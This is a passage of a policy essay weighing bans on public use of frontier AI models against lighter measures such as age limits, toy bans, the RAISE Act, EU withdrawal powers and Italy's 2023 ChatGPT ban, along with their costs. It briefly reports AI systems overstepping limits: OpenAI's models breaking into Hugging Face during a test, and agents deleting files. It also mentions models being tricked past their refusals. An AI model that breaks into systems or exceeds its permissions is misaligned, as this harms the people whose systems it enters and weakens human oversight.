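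Some measures exclude minors altogether. Public Citizen's tracker of state bills, *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots*, lists a New York law enacted in 2026 that bans AI companions for minors on social media platforms. In 2025, California's legislature passed a broader bill, AB 1064, which would have kept every AI companion from minors unless the companion was "not foreseeably capable" of harming a child (Rogers 2026). Governor Gavin Newsom did not sign it and instead chose a law that required safeguards. Open-ended chatbots seem unlikely to have met the AB 1064 standard, so the bill would probably have worked as a ban.

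Age limits are attractive mainly because they preserve adults' access, but they don't reduce the risks adults face. A company can enforce them only if it knows how old its users are, and a check strict enough to stop a determined fifteen-year-old will usually require adults to prove their age as well.

### The bans on talking toys

California and New York have each banned one kind of AI product for a fixed period. California's law, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 September 2026, forbids anyone to make or sell a toy containing a companion chatbot. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026), the ban covers toys for children under 16 and expires on 1 January 2031. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed a similar law on 24 November. Under the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the ban starts 90 days after signing, on 22 February 2027,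 and ends five years later. Companies face penalties of up to $15,000 per day for each violation, and the state does not have to prove that a toy injured anyone.

*Hochul signs five-year ban on AI chatbot toys in New York* (2026) describes a consumer group's tests of toys marketed to children aged 3 to 12. Some toys discussed sexually explicit topics in detail or suggested where a child might find matches. The toys had few or no parental controls. Their safeguards also weakened as conversations went on, so a parent briefly testing one in a shop would probably have missed the problem.

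California already had rules for operators of companion chatbots, and legislators could have waited to see whether those rules improved AI toys before deciding if a ban was necessary. The state's retailers' association opposed the bill, according to the California State Assembly, while the American Academy of Pediatrics in California supported it. *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor's Desk*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office, argues that the toys lack proper safety guardrails for the children they target. The bans also take little away, since children can still have toys that don't hold conversations and adults keep every chatbot they had before.

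The toy laws are a weak precedent for banning a frontier model, whose users would lose far more, but a better one for removing a model from one setting where its safeguards fail. Senator Steve Padilla's office notes that the toys run on the same technology as chatbots such as Grok, but neither state has banned the chatbots.

### Approval before release, and what became of the RAISE Act

A government can also require developers to get permission before releasing a model, as drug companies must before selling a medicine. China has required a version of this since August 2023, when its interim rules for generative AI took effect. Under those rules, services offered to the public that could influence opinion need a security assessment and an official filing. Pre-release approval bans a model until the regulator approves it. It can also cover open-weight models, because the regulator decides before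 anyone outside the developer has a copy. Its weaknesses are that it delays releases and that the regulator needs staff who can tell a good safety case from a bad one.

New York considered a different rule, which would have let developers judge the risk themselves and held them accountable afterwards. According to National Law Review, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, covered models whose training took more than 10^26 computational operations and cost over $100 million, as well as some smaller models derived from them. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) quotes the bill as barring a large developer from deploying such a model if doing so would "create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". This prohibition was close to the third premise of the argument for a ban.

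The prohibition did not last. Hochul proposed what City & State (2025) called a "complete rewrite", and signed the bill on 19 December 2025 after the two sides had agreed on amendments for the following year. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* noted that the agreed changes were not yet in the enacted text. The amendments became law on 27 March 2026. Cooley reports that they removed the restriction on deployment and a requirement for annual independent audits.

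The version that takes effect on 1 January 2027 relies mostly on disclosure. Large developers must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to, for example, the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) adds that developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about such risks. So a developer that reported an unreasonable risk and released the model anyway would no longer break a New York rule on deployment.

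There is a respectable case for the change, because the old text did not give a probability at which risk becomes unreasonable, and a developer could have learned the answer only after a disaster or a lawsuit. But courts regularly apply standards of reasonable care in negligence cases, and a vague prohibition can still deter the most reckless releases. Disclosure helps only if someone who reads it has the power to act on it.

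### Bans on particular uses

In July 2026, the European Union increased the number of practices forbidden by Article 5 of its AI Act from eight to ten, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes. One new prohibition concerns sexual images of identifiable people made without their consent, and the other concerns child sexual abuse material. Both have applied since 2 December 2026.

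Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended Act, shows that the new rules bar companies from putting two kinds of system on the market. The first is a system intended for making such material. The second is a system that will foreseeably and reproducibly make it without significant technical modification, and that lacks "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures" to prevent this and to correct misuse.

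The second rule bans public use of AI systems that lack adequate safeguards against two specific harms. It doesn't require the withdrawal of every image generator, and a developer can return to the market by fixing its safeguards. The rule doesn't specify what counts as "reasonable and adequate", much as the company frameworks don't specify what counts as an acceptable risk. The first disputes under the rule should show whether regulators can apply such a standard. A legislature that wanted to extend the rule to AI assistance with weapons or cyberattacks would do well to wait for those disputes if it can.

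Most of the older prohibitions in Article 5 concern what people do with AI. Employers and schools may not use it to infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Nobody may use it to build a facial recognition database by indiscriminately scraping photographs from the internet. The public loses little from these bans because the underlying models stay available for other purposes. They work best on organisations that can't easily hide what they do and have a reputation or a licence to lose. Someone planning a biological attack is already prepared to break the law, so prohibiting the use of AI for it would add almost no deterrence.

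The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched at the UN General Assembly in September 2025, asked governments to agree on red lines for AI by the end of 2026. It separates red lines on uses, such as handing nuclear launch decisions to AI, from red lines on behaviours, meaning what a system is able to do. Examples of such behaviours include helping people develop weapons of mass destruction and self-copying without human authorisation. The campaign does not endorse any specific line and leaves the definitions to negotiations between scientists and diplomats.

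The organisers argue that red lines are feasible because they are the least that states can agree on, and even rival governments want to avoid disasters that cross borders. They point to the Biological Weapons Convention, which states negotiated during the Cold War. A reader of the call objected that this treaty has poor verification and that the Soviet Union violated it. The organisers agreed, and said this was why they had asked for verification and enforcement. Another reader doubted that a red line on self-improvement would hold, since companies already use AI in much of their research and could have a human rubber-stamp its decisions.

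Red lines on behaviours can amount to a ban on public use. If a general-purpose model helps people develop weapons and nobody can reliably prevent this, prohibiting the deployment of systems that do so bans public use of the model. The call's milder example, for cyberattacks, would forbid only the "uncontrolled release" of agents able to disrupt critical infrastructure, which leaves room for a programme like Glasswing.

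### Orders to withdraw a system

The most severe measure short of a general ban is an order to withdraw one product. European law treats finished AI systems separately from the general-purpose models inside them. For systems, *Article 79* of the AI Act, in the European Commission's online edition, requires a national authority that finds a risky system in breach of the rules to order the company to fix, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days. If the company does not act, the authority must prohibit or restrict the system itself, and other countries then have three months to object. *Article 82*, in the same edition, also lets authorities order corrections to high-risk systems that comply with every rule but still endanger people. Most of the detailed rules for high-risk systems don't apply yet, because the July amendments delayed them by 12 to 16 months.

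For models, the power belongs to the European Commission. Under the Commission's *Article 93*, it may request that a developer add safeguards if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a risk to the whole Union. It may also request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Before making any request, the Commission's AI Office can open talks with the developer, and the Commission can make any safeguards the developer offers legally binding. A developer that refuses a request risks a fine of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

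These powers over models took effect on 2 August 2026, and the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In September, after a series of incidents with OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026) noted in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not mentioned a recall in connection with specific incidents before.

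A European government that wants to stop a dangerous model therefore has a legal route that doesn't need a new ban, but it is less clear whether that route is quick enough. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in July. A withdrawal order also comes after release, when some of the harm may already have happened.

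### Do the lighter measures rely on the same safeguards?

A supporter of a full ban can object that lesser measures are circular, since they respond to the failure of safeguards with more safeguards. The objection applies to only some of these measures, because they depend on different things.

| Measure | What has to work | With open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Staged release | Harms must appear early and in a small group | The developer can't take back a stage |
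| Vetted access | Identity checks and security at every user | Fails once one copy leaks |
| Routing | A filter must recognise risky requests | Users can remove the filter |
| Age limits | The company must know users' ages | No company is there to check |
| Approval before release | The regulator must judge the evidence well | Works, if it comes before publication |
| Ban on a use | Users must fear getting caught | Same as for hosted models |
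| Withdrawal order | Someone must notice the harm in time | Existing copies remain |

The objection applies most to routing. If testers keep tricking a model into dangerous answers, a filter built by the same company may have similar blind spots. The objection applies much less to vetted access, which would give considerable protection even if the model never refused anything. When a model's refusals have failed, a regulator should first look at measures that don't depend on refusals, and it can often find one short of a full ban.

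A better argument for a full ban is that it is simpler to administer. Switching off a service for everyone requires fewer judgements than vetting thousands of applicants or checking a filter after each update, and a small agency might enforce a crude rule better than a refined one. Under the necessity test, a lighter measure counts as an alternative only if someone can carry it out. But the burden a ban places on the public still matters, and a government can hire more inspectors to make a lighter measure workable.

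### Resilience instead of restriction

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists known for their scepticism about AI hype, reject much of this approach. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that governments should put resilience (society's ability to withstand and recover from harm) ahead of restriction.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that safeguards inside a model are limited because whether an output is harmful often depends on information the model doesn't have. A persuasive email may be marketing or fraud, and the text can be identical in both cases. They conclude that the main defences should sit where an attack would land. This means using spam filters and browser warnings against fraudulent email, and repairing security flaws before hackers find them.

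Narayanan and Kapoor also think restriction is self-defeating. The cost of building a model with a given ability keeps falling, so a government that wants to keep that ability scarce must control more and more people. Restriction also leaves AI with a few companies, so a failure at one of them affects everyone who depends on it. Resilience avoids both problems because it doesn't require anyone to know which models are dangerous or who has them. They believe there will be time to build resilience, since organisations take years to change how they work even when a technology is ready.

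If they are right, inadequate safeguards are a poor reason to ban a model, and the government should spend its effort on hospitals' computer security and on systems for reporting AI incidents. These measures would help no matter which model an attacker used.

One reply is that some harms are largely irreversible. A bank can refund a customer after a fraud, but no one can reverse the deaths from a pandemic, and making and distributing a vaccine takes months even when the science goes well. The point about context is also weaker for such harms, because very few people have a good reason to ask a public chatbot how to make a pathogen more transmissible, whereas a request for marketing copy is usually innocent.

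The assumption about time is also open to doubt. A hospital may need years to replace its software, but a criminal can adopt a new tool without going through a procurement process. The first Glasswing partners found their 10,000 serious flaws in only about two months. Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly cite this as a success for defenders, but it also suggests how much attackers might have found if Anthropic had released the model to everyone on the first day.

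There is little direct evidence on which side adapts faster. The shortage of data on defences outside the model should worry anyone who proposes relying on them, but supporters of restriction also lack long experience with restricted frontier models.

Restricting a model can also give people time to build resilience. The software developer Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, judged the limits on Mythos Preview necessary because the software industry needed time to prepare. On this view, a government temporarily restricts a dangerous ability and uses the delay to repair what the ability could break. This answers the objection that restrictions can't last, because this kind is meant to be temporary. But it works only if there is something to repair and someone is paying for the repairs, so a regulator that restricts a model for this reason should be able to identify both.

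## Whether a ban would reduce the risk

Even when safeguards are inadequate and nothing milder would work as well, a ban passes the suitability test only if it reduces the harm it is meant to prevent. How much a ban on public use reduces that harm depends on who causes it and on what people do once they lose access to the system.

### Which risks a ban can reach

A ban on public AI use most directly addresses misuse by outsiders. If a criminal would have used a model to break into a hospital's network, the ban would take away their access to it. But this reduces the danger only if the criminal's next-best tool is clearly worse.

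In the earlier example of an imaginary chatbot with 12 successful misuses a week, a ban prevents only two, because a free downloadable model would allow the other ten. But the ban may also cause some misuse. The chatbot's safeguards were stopping another 1,188 attempts a week, and some of those people gave up when it refused. Under a ban, they may go straight to a downloadable model that has no working refusals and no company monitoring its use. If the ban moved an extra 10% of these attempts to the weaker downloadable model, and one in fifty succeeded, it would cause about 2.4 misuses a week, slightly more than the two it prevents.

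But if the chatbot can do something dangerous that no free model can, all twelve successes depend on it. Attempts with weaker models fail, so a ban prevents nearly all the harm. A ban on public use is therefore most suitable when a dangerous ability is new, and becomes less suitable as other developers release comparable models.

A ban should reduce accidents more reliably than misuse. Most people who follow an AI's bad advice about a drug dose, or whose AI agent deletes their company's files, aren't determined to use AI and would stop if it were banned. A ban on a single product is less reliable, because its users may move to a competitor that makes more mistakes.

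A ban on public use would not directly prevent loss of control inside the developer, because internal deployment continues. For example, it would not have stopped OpenAI's models from breaking into Hugging Face, which happened during one of OpenAI's own tests. A ban would keep a misbehaving model away from millions of users' accounts and machines. It could also indirectly reduce or increase the risk, because the developer would lose the income that pays for training but could use the computers that had served the public for research.

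A ban on public use also doesn't restrict state use. A government that wants AI for surveillance or weapons can exempt its own agencies or deal with the developer directly, and a foreign government isn't bound by the ban. Such a ban would therefore do little to prevent a model from escaping or a state from abusing AI. Limits on development or on what governments may do would address those risks better.

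### How the ability gets out anyway

A ban applies to a particular system, but what people want is the ability, and they may be able to get it elsewhere.

After a ban, attackers' simplest source of AI would be a model they have already downloaded. Old copies don't improve, so they become less useful to attackers as defenders fix the flaws those copies can find. The next open model is a bigger worry. In October 2025, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. A year earlier, using a different method, it had put the gap at about a year. In late 2026, the gap was still a matter of months. These figures cover general ability. A regulator would need to know the gap in the specific ability it fears, since an open model may match a closed one at writing software but be much worse at planning an attack.

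A ban on a closed model can keep an ability scarce only until open models catch up. If open models catch up six months after the closed model's release, and the government bans the closed model four months after its release, the ban keeps the ability scarce for about two months. Extending the ban for another year would add little protection against misuse unless the government could also stop the open release.

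A ban is harder to enforce against foreign services than domestic ones, because a company with no staff or assets in the country can ignore the government's orders. The government can tell internet providers, app stores and banks to block the service, which will put off casual users. But people can get round a simple block with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a connection appear to come from another country.

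Access can also be resold. Most bans would exempt some users, such as vetted laboratories or customers abroad, and an exempt user can charge others to send requests through its account. Resale is easier to stop than the other ways around a ban because the developer still runs the model and can look for accounts with unusual patterns of use and close them.

A rival can copy much of a model's ability without seeing its weights. In a process called distillation, the rival sends the model a very large number of questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. The copy may not refuse the requests that the original refuses. A ban mostly prevents this kind of copying if the public never had access to the model, but it comes too late if the model has been on sale for months, because rivals already have their answers.

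The effect of a ban therefore depends heavily on its timing. Even if a government withholds a hosted model before release, the ability can leak through thieves and exempt users, or someone else can develop it independently. A government that waits until a year after release also has to deal with whatever others have copied from the model by then.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

The best-measured example is Italy's ban on ChatGPT in spring 2023. On 20 March a fault exposed some users' chat histories and personal information to other users. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority issued an urgent order temporarily barring OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy.

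The regulator complained that OpenAI did not properly tell people it was collecting their data, had no legal basis for using the data in training, sometimes produced false information about people, and did not check users' ages. The order was about data protection, not whether the chatbot might help a criminal. OpenAI responded by blocking connections from Italy on 31 March. Strictly speaking, this was a suspension, but nearly everyone calls it a ban.

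The regulator's second order, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023), soon set nine conditions for lifting the ban and required OpenAI to meet seven of them by 30 April. Among other things, the company had to explain how it used personal data in training, let people object to this use, and stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data. The other two conditions were a publicity campaign in the Italian media by 15 May and a plan for age verification by 31 May.

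Some of the conditions for restoring the service were modest. OpenAI had to ask users their age but did not have to verify their answers. It also had to correct false information about people on request, or delete their data if correction was technically impossible. The regulator evidently knew that nobody could make a chatbot reliably truthful in three weeks, and accepted measures that OpenAI could carry out instead.

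OpenAI restored the service on 28 April, after a four-week ban. ANSA's *More transparency, user rights from ChatGPT* (2023) quoted the regulator's explanation that the company had given users and non-users more information and clarified several points.

OpenAI had more trouble with the conditions it could meet after its return. In November 2024 the regulator fined the company €15 million for several alleged violations, including failure to carry out the publicity campaign. A Rome court, the Tribunale Ordinario di Roma (2026), annulled the decision in March 2026 because the Italian regulator should have handed the case to its Irish counterpart once OpenAI had an established European base in Ireland. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* notes that the court never examined whether OpenAI had broken data protection law, so it neither upheld nor rejected the accusations.

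The ban was effective at getting the company to act. Within 17 days of receiving the regulator's conditions, OpenAI had done enough for the regulator to let it return, but the dispute over its later obligations was still in court three years afterwards. A regulator that considers a safeguard essential should require it before the service returns.

### Did Italians stop using it?

The main studies of the ban measured its effects on work and share prices, not whether it protected anyone's privacy. Those effects indirectly indicate whether people actually lost access. If every programmer had immediately bypassed the block, the ban should have had little lasting effect on their output.

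*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) followed more than 36,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It compared the four working days before Italy's ban with the four after, then compared the change in Italy with the change in Austria, France and Spain. This design removes the effects of anything that influenced all four countries equally, such as the approach of Easter.

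Overall, the researchers found no significant change in the amount or quality of Italian programmers' output, except that the programmers closed fewer "issues" (reported bugs or tasks). Less experienced programmers did better without ChatGPT. In the first two working days, they were about 10% more likely to produce something on a given day, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. When the researchers correct for having tested many outcomes, the improvement in accepted changes remains, but the evidence for the increase in output becomes weak.

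People who cite this research often give a much larger figure from an early version. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) reported that output fell by around 50% in the first two business days. That figure came from a smaller sample and counted only releases of finished versions of programs, which are rare, by users who listed an employer or other organisation. Broader measures of activity in the same paper showed no significant fall. The 2024 version replaces this one, so the 50% figure is not a sound estimate of how a ban affects programmers.

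Kreitmeir and Raschky also looked for signs of evasion. On the first working day after the ban, an index of Italian Google searches about VPNs rose by 52 points, and it averaged about 21 points above the expected level over the week. (The index runs from 0 to 100, where 100 is the country's own peak interest in the topic.) The use of Tor bridges, which hide a person's connection and are hard to block, rose by roughly 9%. The researchers had no daily figures for actual VPN use, but plenty of Italians clearly looked for a way round the ban within days.

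A longer study suggests that many Italian programmers did not find a way around the ban, or did not bother. In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) tracked 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the ban to four weeks after it, and found that losing ChatGPT reduced Italian programmers' productivity by 6.4%. They attribute the difference from the earlier result mainly to the length of the study, because software projects go through cycles of design, coding and testing that a few days of data can't capture.

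The two studies disagree about beginners. Bonabi and colleagues found that beginners gained the most productivity from ChatGPT, while Kreitmeir and Raschky found that beginners briefly did better without it. They could both be right if beginners without ChatGPT worked more carefully for a few days and then got stuck, but neither study shows this.

Stock prices are another indirect measure. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, matched 228 listed Italian companies with 228 similar ones elsewhere in Europe. During the ban, Italian companies in the industries most exposed to generative AI, such as information and professional services, lost about 9% of their value relative to less exposed ones. The Italian market as a whole did not react significantly.

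A 9% loss is far too large to be explained by four weeks without a chatbot. The shares also did not noticeably recover in the two months after ChatGPT came back, and the researchers suggest that investors may have been worried about future regulation. If so, the figure reflects fear of what Italy might do next more than the tool's value in April 2023. The 9% figure no longer appears in the abstract of the journal version, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025).

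The published study has better evidence on suitability. It used software that detects AI-written text on financial analysts' reports, and found that analysts in Italy used AI less during the ban. They also issued fewer forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same companies. As a group, these professionals cut back even though they had good reason to keep using the tool and could afford a way round the block. One likely reason is that many employers forbid VPNs on their networks.

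### What four weeks in 2023 can't tell us

Italy's experience shows that a national ban can reduce use of a hosted chatbot even when evasion is easy. It provides much less evidence on whether a ban would reduce serious harm, because the people who stopped were mostly ordinary users. Most of the misuse risk comes from the few who would take some trouble to continue, so a ban could cut total use by 90% and still leave most of the dangerous use in place.

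The ban also covered only ChatGPT. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built with OpenAI's technology, stayed available throughout. Many people expected ChatGPT to return, so they had little reason to rebuild a business around a foreign supplier or start a black market. Both would be more likely if a ban lasted a year.

In 2023 ChatGPT mostly answered questions, and many companies had barely started to use it. Today's agents do long jobs inside companies' own systems, so more people would have a strong reason to evade a ban. But a business that runs agents through a paid contract leaves invoices and other records, which makes its use easier to police than a student's free account. It isn't clear which effect would be larger.

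### The argument that a pause backfires

Some critics think a halt would increase the risk. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, made this argument in 2023 in a debate about whether to pause the training of more powerful models. Belrose was arguing against a pause in development, so only parts of the argument apply to a ban on public use.

A ban on public use could slow safety research, which has advanced largely by testing real models and seeing what goes wrong. Researchers who can study only old models may solve problems that the next ones don't have. Under a ban, the developer's own researchers would keep their access but lose the reports of millions of users, and independent researchers might lose access altogether. An exemption for research would solve much of the problem for independent researchers. The users' reports would be harder to replace, because no team of testers can imitate everything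 the public does.

Belrose also argued that a pause would give the lead to people who care less about safety, because research would move to countries outside the agreement or go underground, and careful companies would obey while others found loopholes. Under a ban on public use, customers would move first. Foreign companies would gain the income that domestic ones lost and could spend it on better models. How serious this is depends on how long the ban lasts and how many countries join it.

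The last part of the argument is that developers could make a sudden leap when a pause in development ends, because chips and training methods would keep improving in the meantime. A ban on public use could have a similar effect if a developer kept improving the model privately. If the model's abilities doubled every six months, an 18-month ban would end with an eightfold jump, and the public would have had no chance to get used to the versions in between or find their flaws. A government could soften the jump by restoring access in stages, but it would have to plan for this before the pressure to reopen everything at once became too strong.

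David Manheim, a policy researcher who also took part in the debate, replied that a moratorium need not stop everything forever. He wanted a negotiated agreement that would restrict more powerful systems, which he considered dangerous by default, and allow those that developers had shown to be safe. He also disputed that a moratorium gives up something valuable, because a powerful AI is useful only if it is safe. He compared building one without knowing whether it is safe to playing Russian roulette with civilisation.

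This is a good answer to the charge that a pause must be indiscriminate. But Manheim conceded that no one at the time thought it feasible to meet the bar for proving a strong AI safe. A moratorium on those terms could last many years, and Belrose's points about evasion and careless rivals become stronger the longer it lasts.

Events since 2023 count against the claim that pausing always means learning less. OpenAI used its two-week halt in August 2026 to install new monitoring, and Anthropic's partners found thousands of flaws with a model the public could not use. But both companies kept working with the restricted models, and neither restriction lasted long enough to show whether a jump would follow. The backfire argument is therefore much stronger against a long halt that stops safety research than against a short ban on public use with an exemption for researchers.

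### The race with China

The most politically influential objection is that a country that holds back will lose to a rival. President Donald Trump made it on 13 September 2026, two days after the heads of leading AI companies called for a slowdown. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump calls the people asking to slow AI down a negative force*, reports Trump as saying that the United States leads China and should stay ahead, and that "whoever wins with AI wins". Trump conceded that guardrails were possible, but said that "negative forces" were bringing up "things that won't happen".

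A serious argument against a ban that binds only American companies is that Chinese companies might still build the same dangerous technology, under a government with fewer checks on its power. AI may determine which country has the strongest military and the most productive economy, and such a government could do great harm with that lead. A promise by China to stop would be worth little unless other countries could verify it.

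This argument is much stronger against a ban on development than against a ban on public use. Under a ban on public use, American developers could keep their best models and the armed forces could keep using them. The country would at first lose sales and business productivity. But sales help pay for research, so if the ban lasted long, the country could eventually lose its technical lead as well.

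Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a worldwide ban on building superintelligence, reject the idea of a race. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a companion page to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that any government that understood the danger would want to join the ban and help enforce it. They point out that North Korea broke international law to get nuclear weapons but has never used them on its enemies, because its leaders don't want to die either.

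They think people who expect cheating imagine leaders who see a 95% chance of great power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. They accept that some state might take that gamble, but claim the real odds are far worse, because nobody is close to being able to control a superintelligence. For governments that remain unconvinced, they propose monitoring and, as a last resort, military force.

If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about the danger, their conclusion about incentives mostly follows, since no government gains by winning a race that kills its own people. But a treaty depends on what leaders believe, and the American president has said publicly that the feared outcomes won't happen. Only much stronger evidence or a frightening accident would convince both Washington and Beijing of the danger. The threat of force is also far less credible against a nuclear power such as China than against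 a small state.

Their reasoning is about superintelligence and applies only partly to the risks that a ban on public use can reduce. A pandemic would cross borders, so China has reason to stop its public from getting help with pathogens whatever the United States does. But a government has much less reason to keep a model that helps with cyberattacks off the market, because it may be happy for people to use it to break into a rival's networks. A country that alone bans public use because of cyberattacks should therefore expect to gain only a few months to fix vulnerabilities.

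## What a ban would cost

The last step of the proportionality test weighs a ban's benefit against its burden, so the decision-maker needs to estimate that burden. The method is similar to the one for marginal risk, and compares what people can do with the system to what they could do with the best legal substitute. Someone who can switch from a banned chatbot to a similar one loses very little. If the law bans every chatbot, people lose much more, because the substitutes are search engines, books and other people.

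### What users would want in return

Most people pay little or nothing for chatbots, so sales figures understate what the public gets from them. Economists instead estimate consumer surplus, the difference between what a product is worth to its users and what they pay for it. In a March 2026 survey for *What is Generative AI Worth?* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues asked each of 1,908 American users whether they would give up all AI tools like ChatGPT for a month in exchange for a randomly chosen sum between $1 and $500. The share of people who refused each amount shows how much the tools are worth to users.

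The average value per user came to $124.50 a month. Across 115 million adult users, that is $172 billion a year, up from $116 billion in July 2025. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, where the same team tracks the estimate, gives a figure of $183 billion for July 2026. The number of users had grown since March, while the average value per user had fallen slightly.

The median user would give up AI for a month for only about $11. If everyone were like the median user, the total loss would be about $16 billion a year. Most of the loss from a ban would therefore fall on a minority, including the 12% who refused even $500. How often someone uses AI is the best predictor of a high valuation, and using it at work also raises the valuation. A ban that exempted some professional use could cost much less than a full ban.

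The $172 billion estimate may be too low. The researchers capped each answer at $500, and a year without AI may be more than twelve times as bad as a month. People may also have forgotten about the AI inside search engines and customer service. But the estimate could instead be too high, because each respondent imagined giving up AI while everyone else kept it. A student who uses a chatbot mainly to keep up with classmates would lose less if the classmates lost theirs too. The estimate also leaves out harms such as compulsive use.

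It makes sense to ask how much money people would accept to give up a product they already have. For a model that nobody outside the company has used, it is more natural to ask how much they would pay to get it, and surveys that ask this usually produce lower figures. By this measure, withholding a model before release costs less than withdrawing it afterwards.

### One new model or all of them

The $172 billion is the value of all the chatbots together, so it doesn't measure what users would lose if a government withdrew only one. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the average user had 2.6 different AI products, and that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude users did not differ significantly in how much they valued AI. In another American survey, *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026), 85.7% used ChatGPT and 77.4% used Gemini, so at least 63% used both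 and would already have a substitute if either were withdrawn.

Suppose 30 million Americans use a new model that is worth 5% more to them than the next-best one. If AI as a whole is worth $124.50 a month to each user, the improvement is worth about $6 per user per month, or $2.2 billion a year in total. These are invented numbers, but they show how withdrawing one model could cost about a hundredth as much as banning them all.

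Some losses would be larger. A company that has built its software around one model would have to test and adjust a replacement, which may take months. Some people would stop using AI rather than switch. When *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) asked 69 paying ChatGPT users how they would respond to a 25% price rise, 14 chose a competitor and 10 said they would stop using AI. If the new model is the first that can do a job, such as finding a certain kind of software flaw, people who need it done would have no substitute.

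The low figure also depends on rival models staying on the market. If the government's reason for withdrawing one model applies equally to three others, the government will probably have to withdraw those too, so it should count the loss of all four from the start.

### What has shown up in productivity

Consumer surplus leaves out most of what businesses gain. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist and former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, believes AI has begun to raise productivity slightly, though he calls the signs "debatable and not large" in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026). In July, he estimated that AI might have added about half a percentage point to American productivity in total since 2019, according to *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (冯, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. In an economy of roughly $30 trillion, that is worth about $150 billion a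 year. Adding this to the $172 billion would count some gains twice, because nearly half of the surveyed users use AI at work.

Economists disagree about whether AI has raised productivity at all. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve staff, attributes the recent rise in productivity mostly to causes that predate generative AI. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* argues that the apparent technology boom disappears after adjusting for the business cycle. But in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, Imas interprets the revised data up to March 2026 as showing the first signs of a gain.

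Fortune (2026) describes an Atlanta Fed survey in which about 750 executives reported larger gains from AI than the researchers could find in measures such as revenue. The researchers attribute the gap to a delay before the gains reach the accounts. Even so, a government that asks businesses what a ban would cost them should expect high estimates.

National averages can also hide large losses for particular workers, as the fall in Italian programmers' output during the 2023 ban suggests. Furman told the July seminar that perhaps 10% of companies had worked out how to get large gains from AI, while most had not yet used it on any scale. A ban on all public AI would badly hurt the first group. Withholding only the newest model would hurt most companies much less, since by Furman's account they use only a small part of what existing models can do.

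A ban could also reduce spending on building AI. Furman estimates that data centres have raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the accompanying stock market boom. A ban could end the boom by convincing investors that the industry had no customers, and in Furman's model the effect on GDP would then roughly reverse. But construction and rising share prices would have boosted spending whatever the buildings were for. A government can make up for lost spending in other ways, so this is a poor reason to keep a dangerous product on sale.

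### The diagnosis study

People who oppose restrictions often cite medicine. In a study published in *Science* on 22 October 2026, Microsoft's system MAI-DxO diagnosed difficult cases far more accurately than doctors did. The system has one language model play a panel of five physicians. One keeps a ranked list of likely diseases, for example, while another argues against the leading diagnosis.

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, describes the test, which uses 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The doctor or AI reads a summary of two or three sentences, then asks questions and orders tests. A separate language model holds the full case file and reveals a finding only when asked for it. If the file lacks a requested result, this model makes up one that fits the case, so that the missing result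 doesn't give anything away. Another model marks the final diagnosis, and the software adds up the estimated cost of the tests.

*Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the published version of Microsoft's diagnostic system got 83% of the complex cases right and 80% of a separate set of emergency department cases. Microsoft AI's announcement, *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026), gives 36% and 47% for the physicians. On the complex cases, the physicians could use textbooks and the internet (Lapid, *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor*, Reuters, 2026), so that comparison was fairer than many.

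However, that test involved no patients. The journal's cases are medical puzzles that a general physician would normally refer to a specialist, and someone had already written down every important finding. In an April study closer to practice, described in Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026), another model received the records of real emergency patients in Boston and outperformed two experienced physicians who had the same information. But this was still a test of diagnosis, and a correct diagnosis helps a patient only if it changes the treatment.

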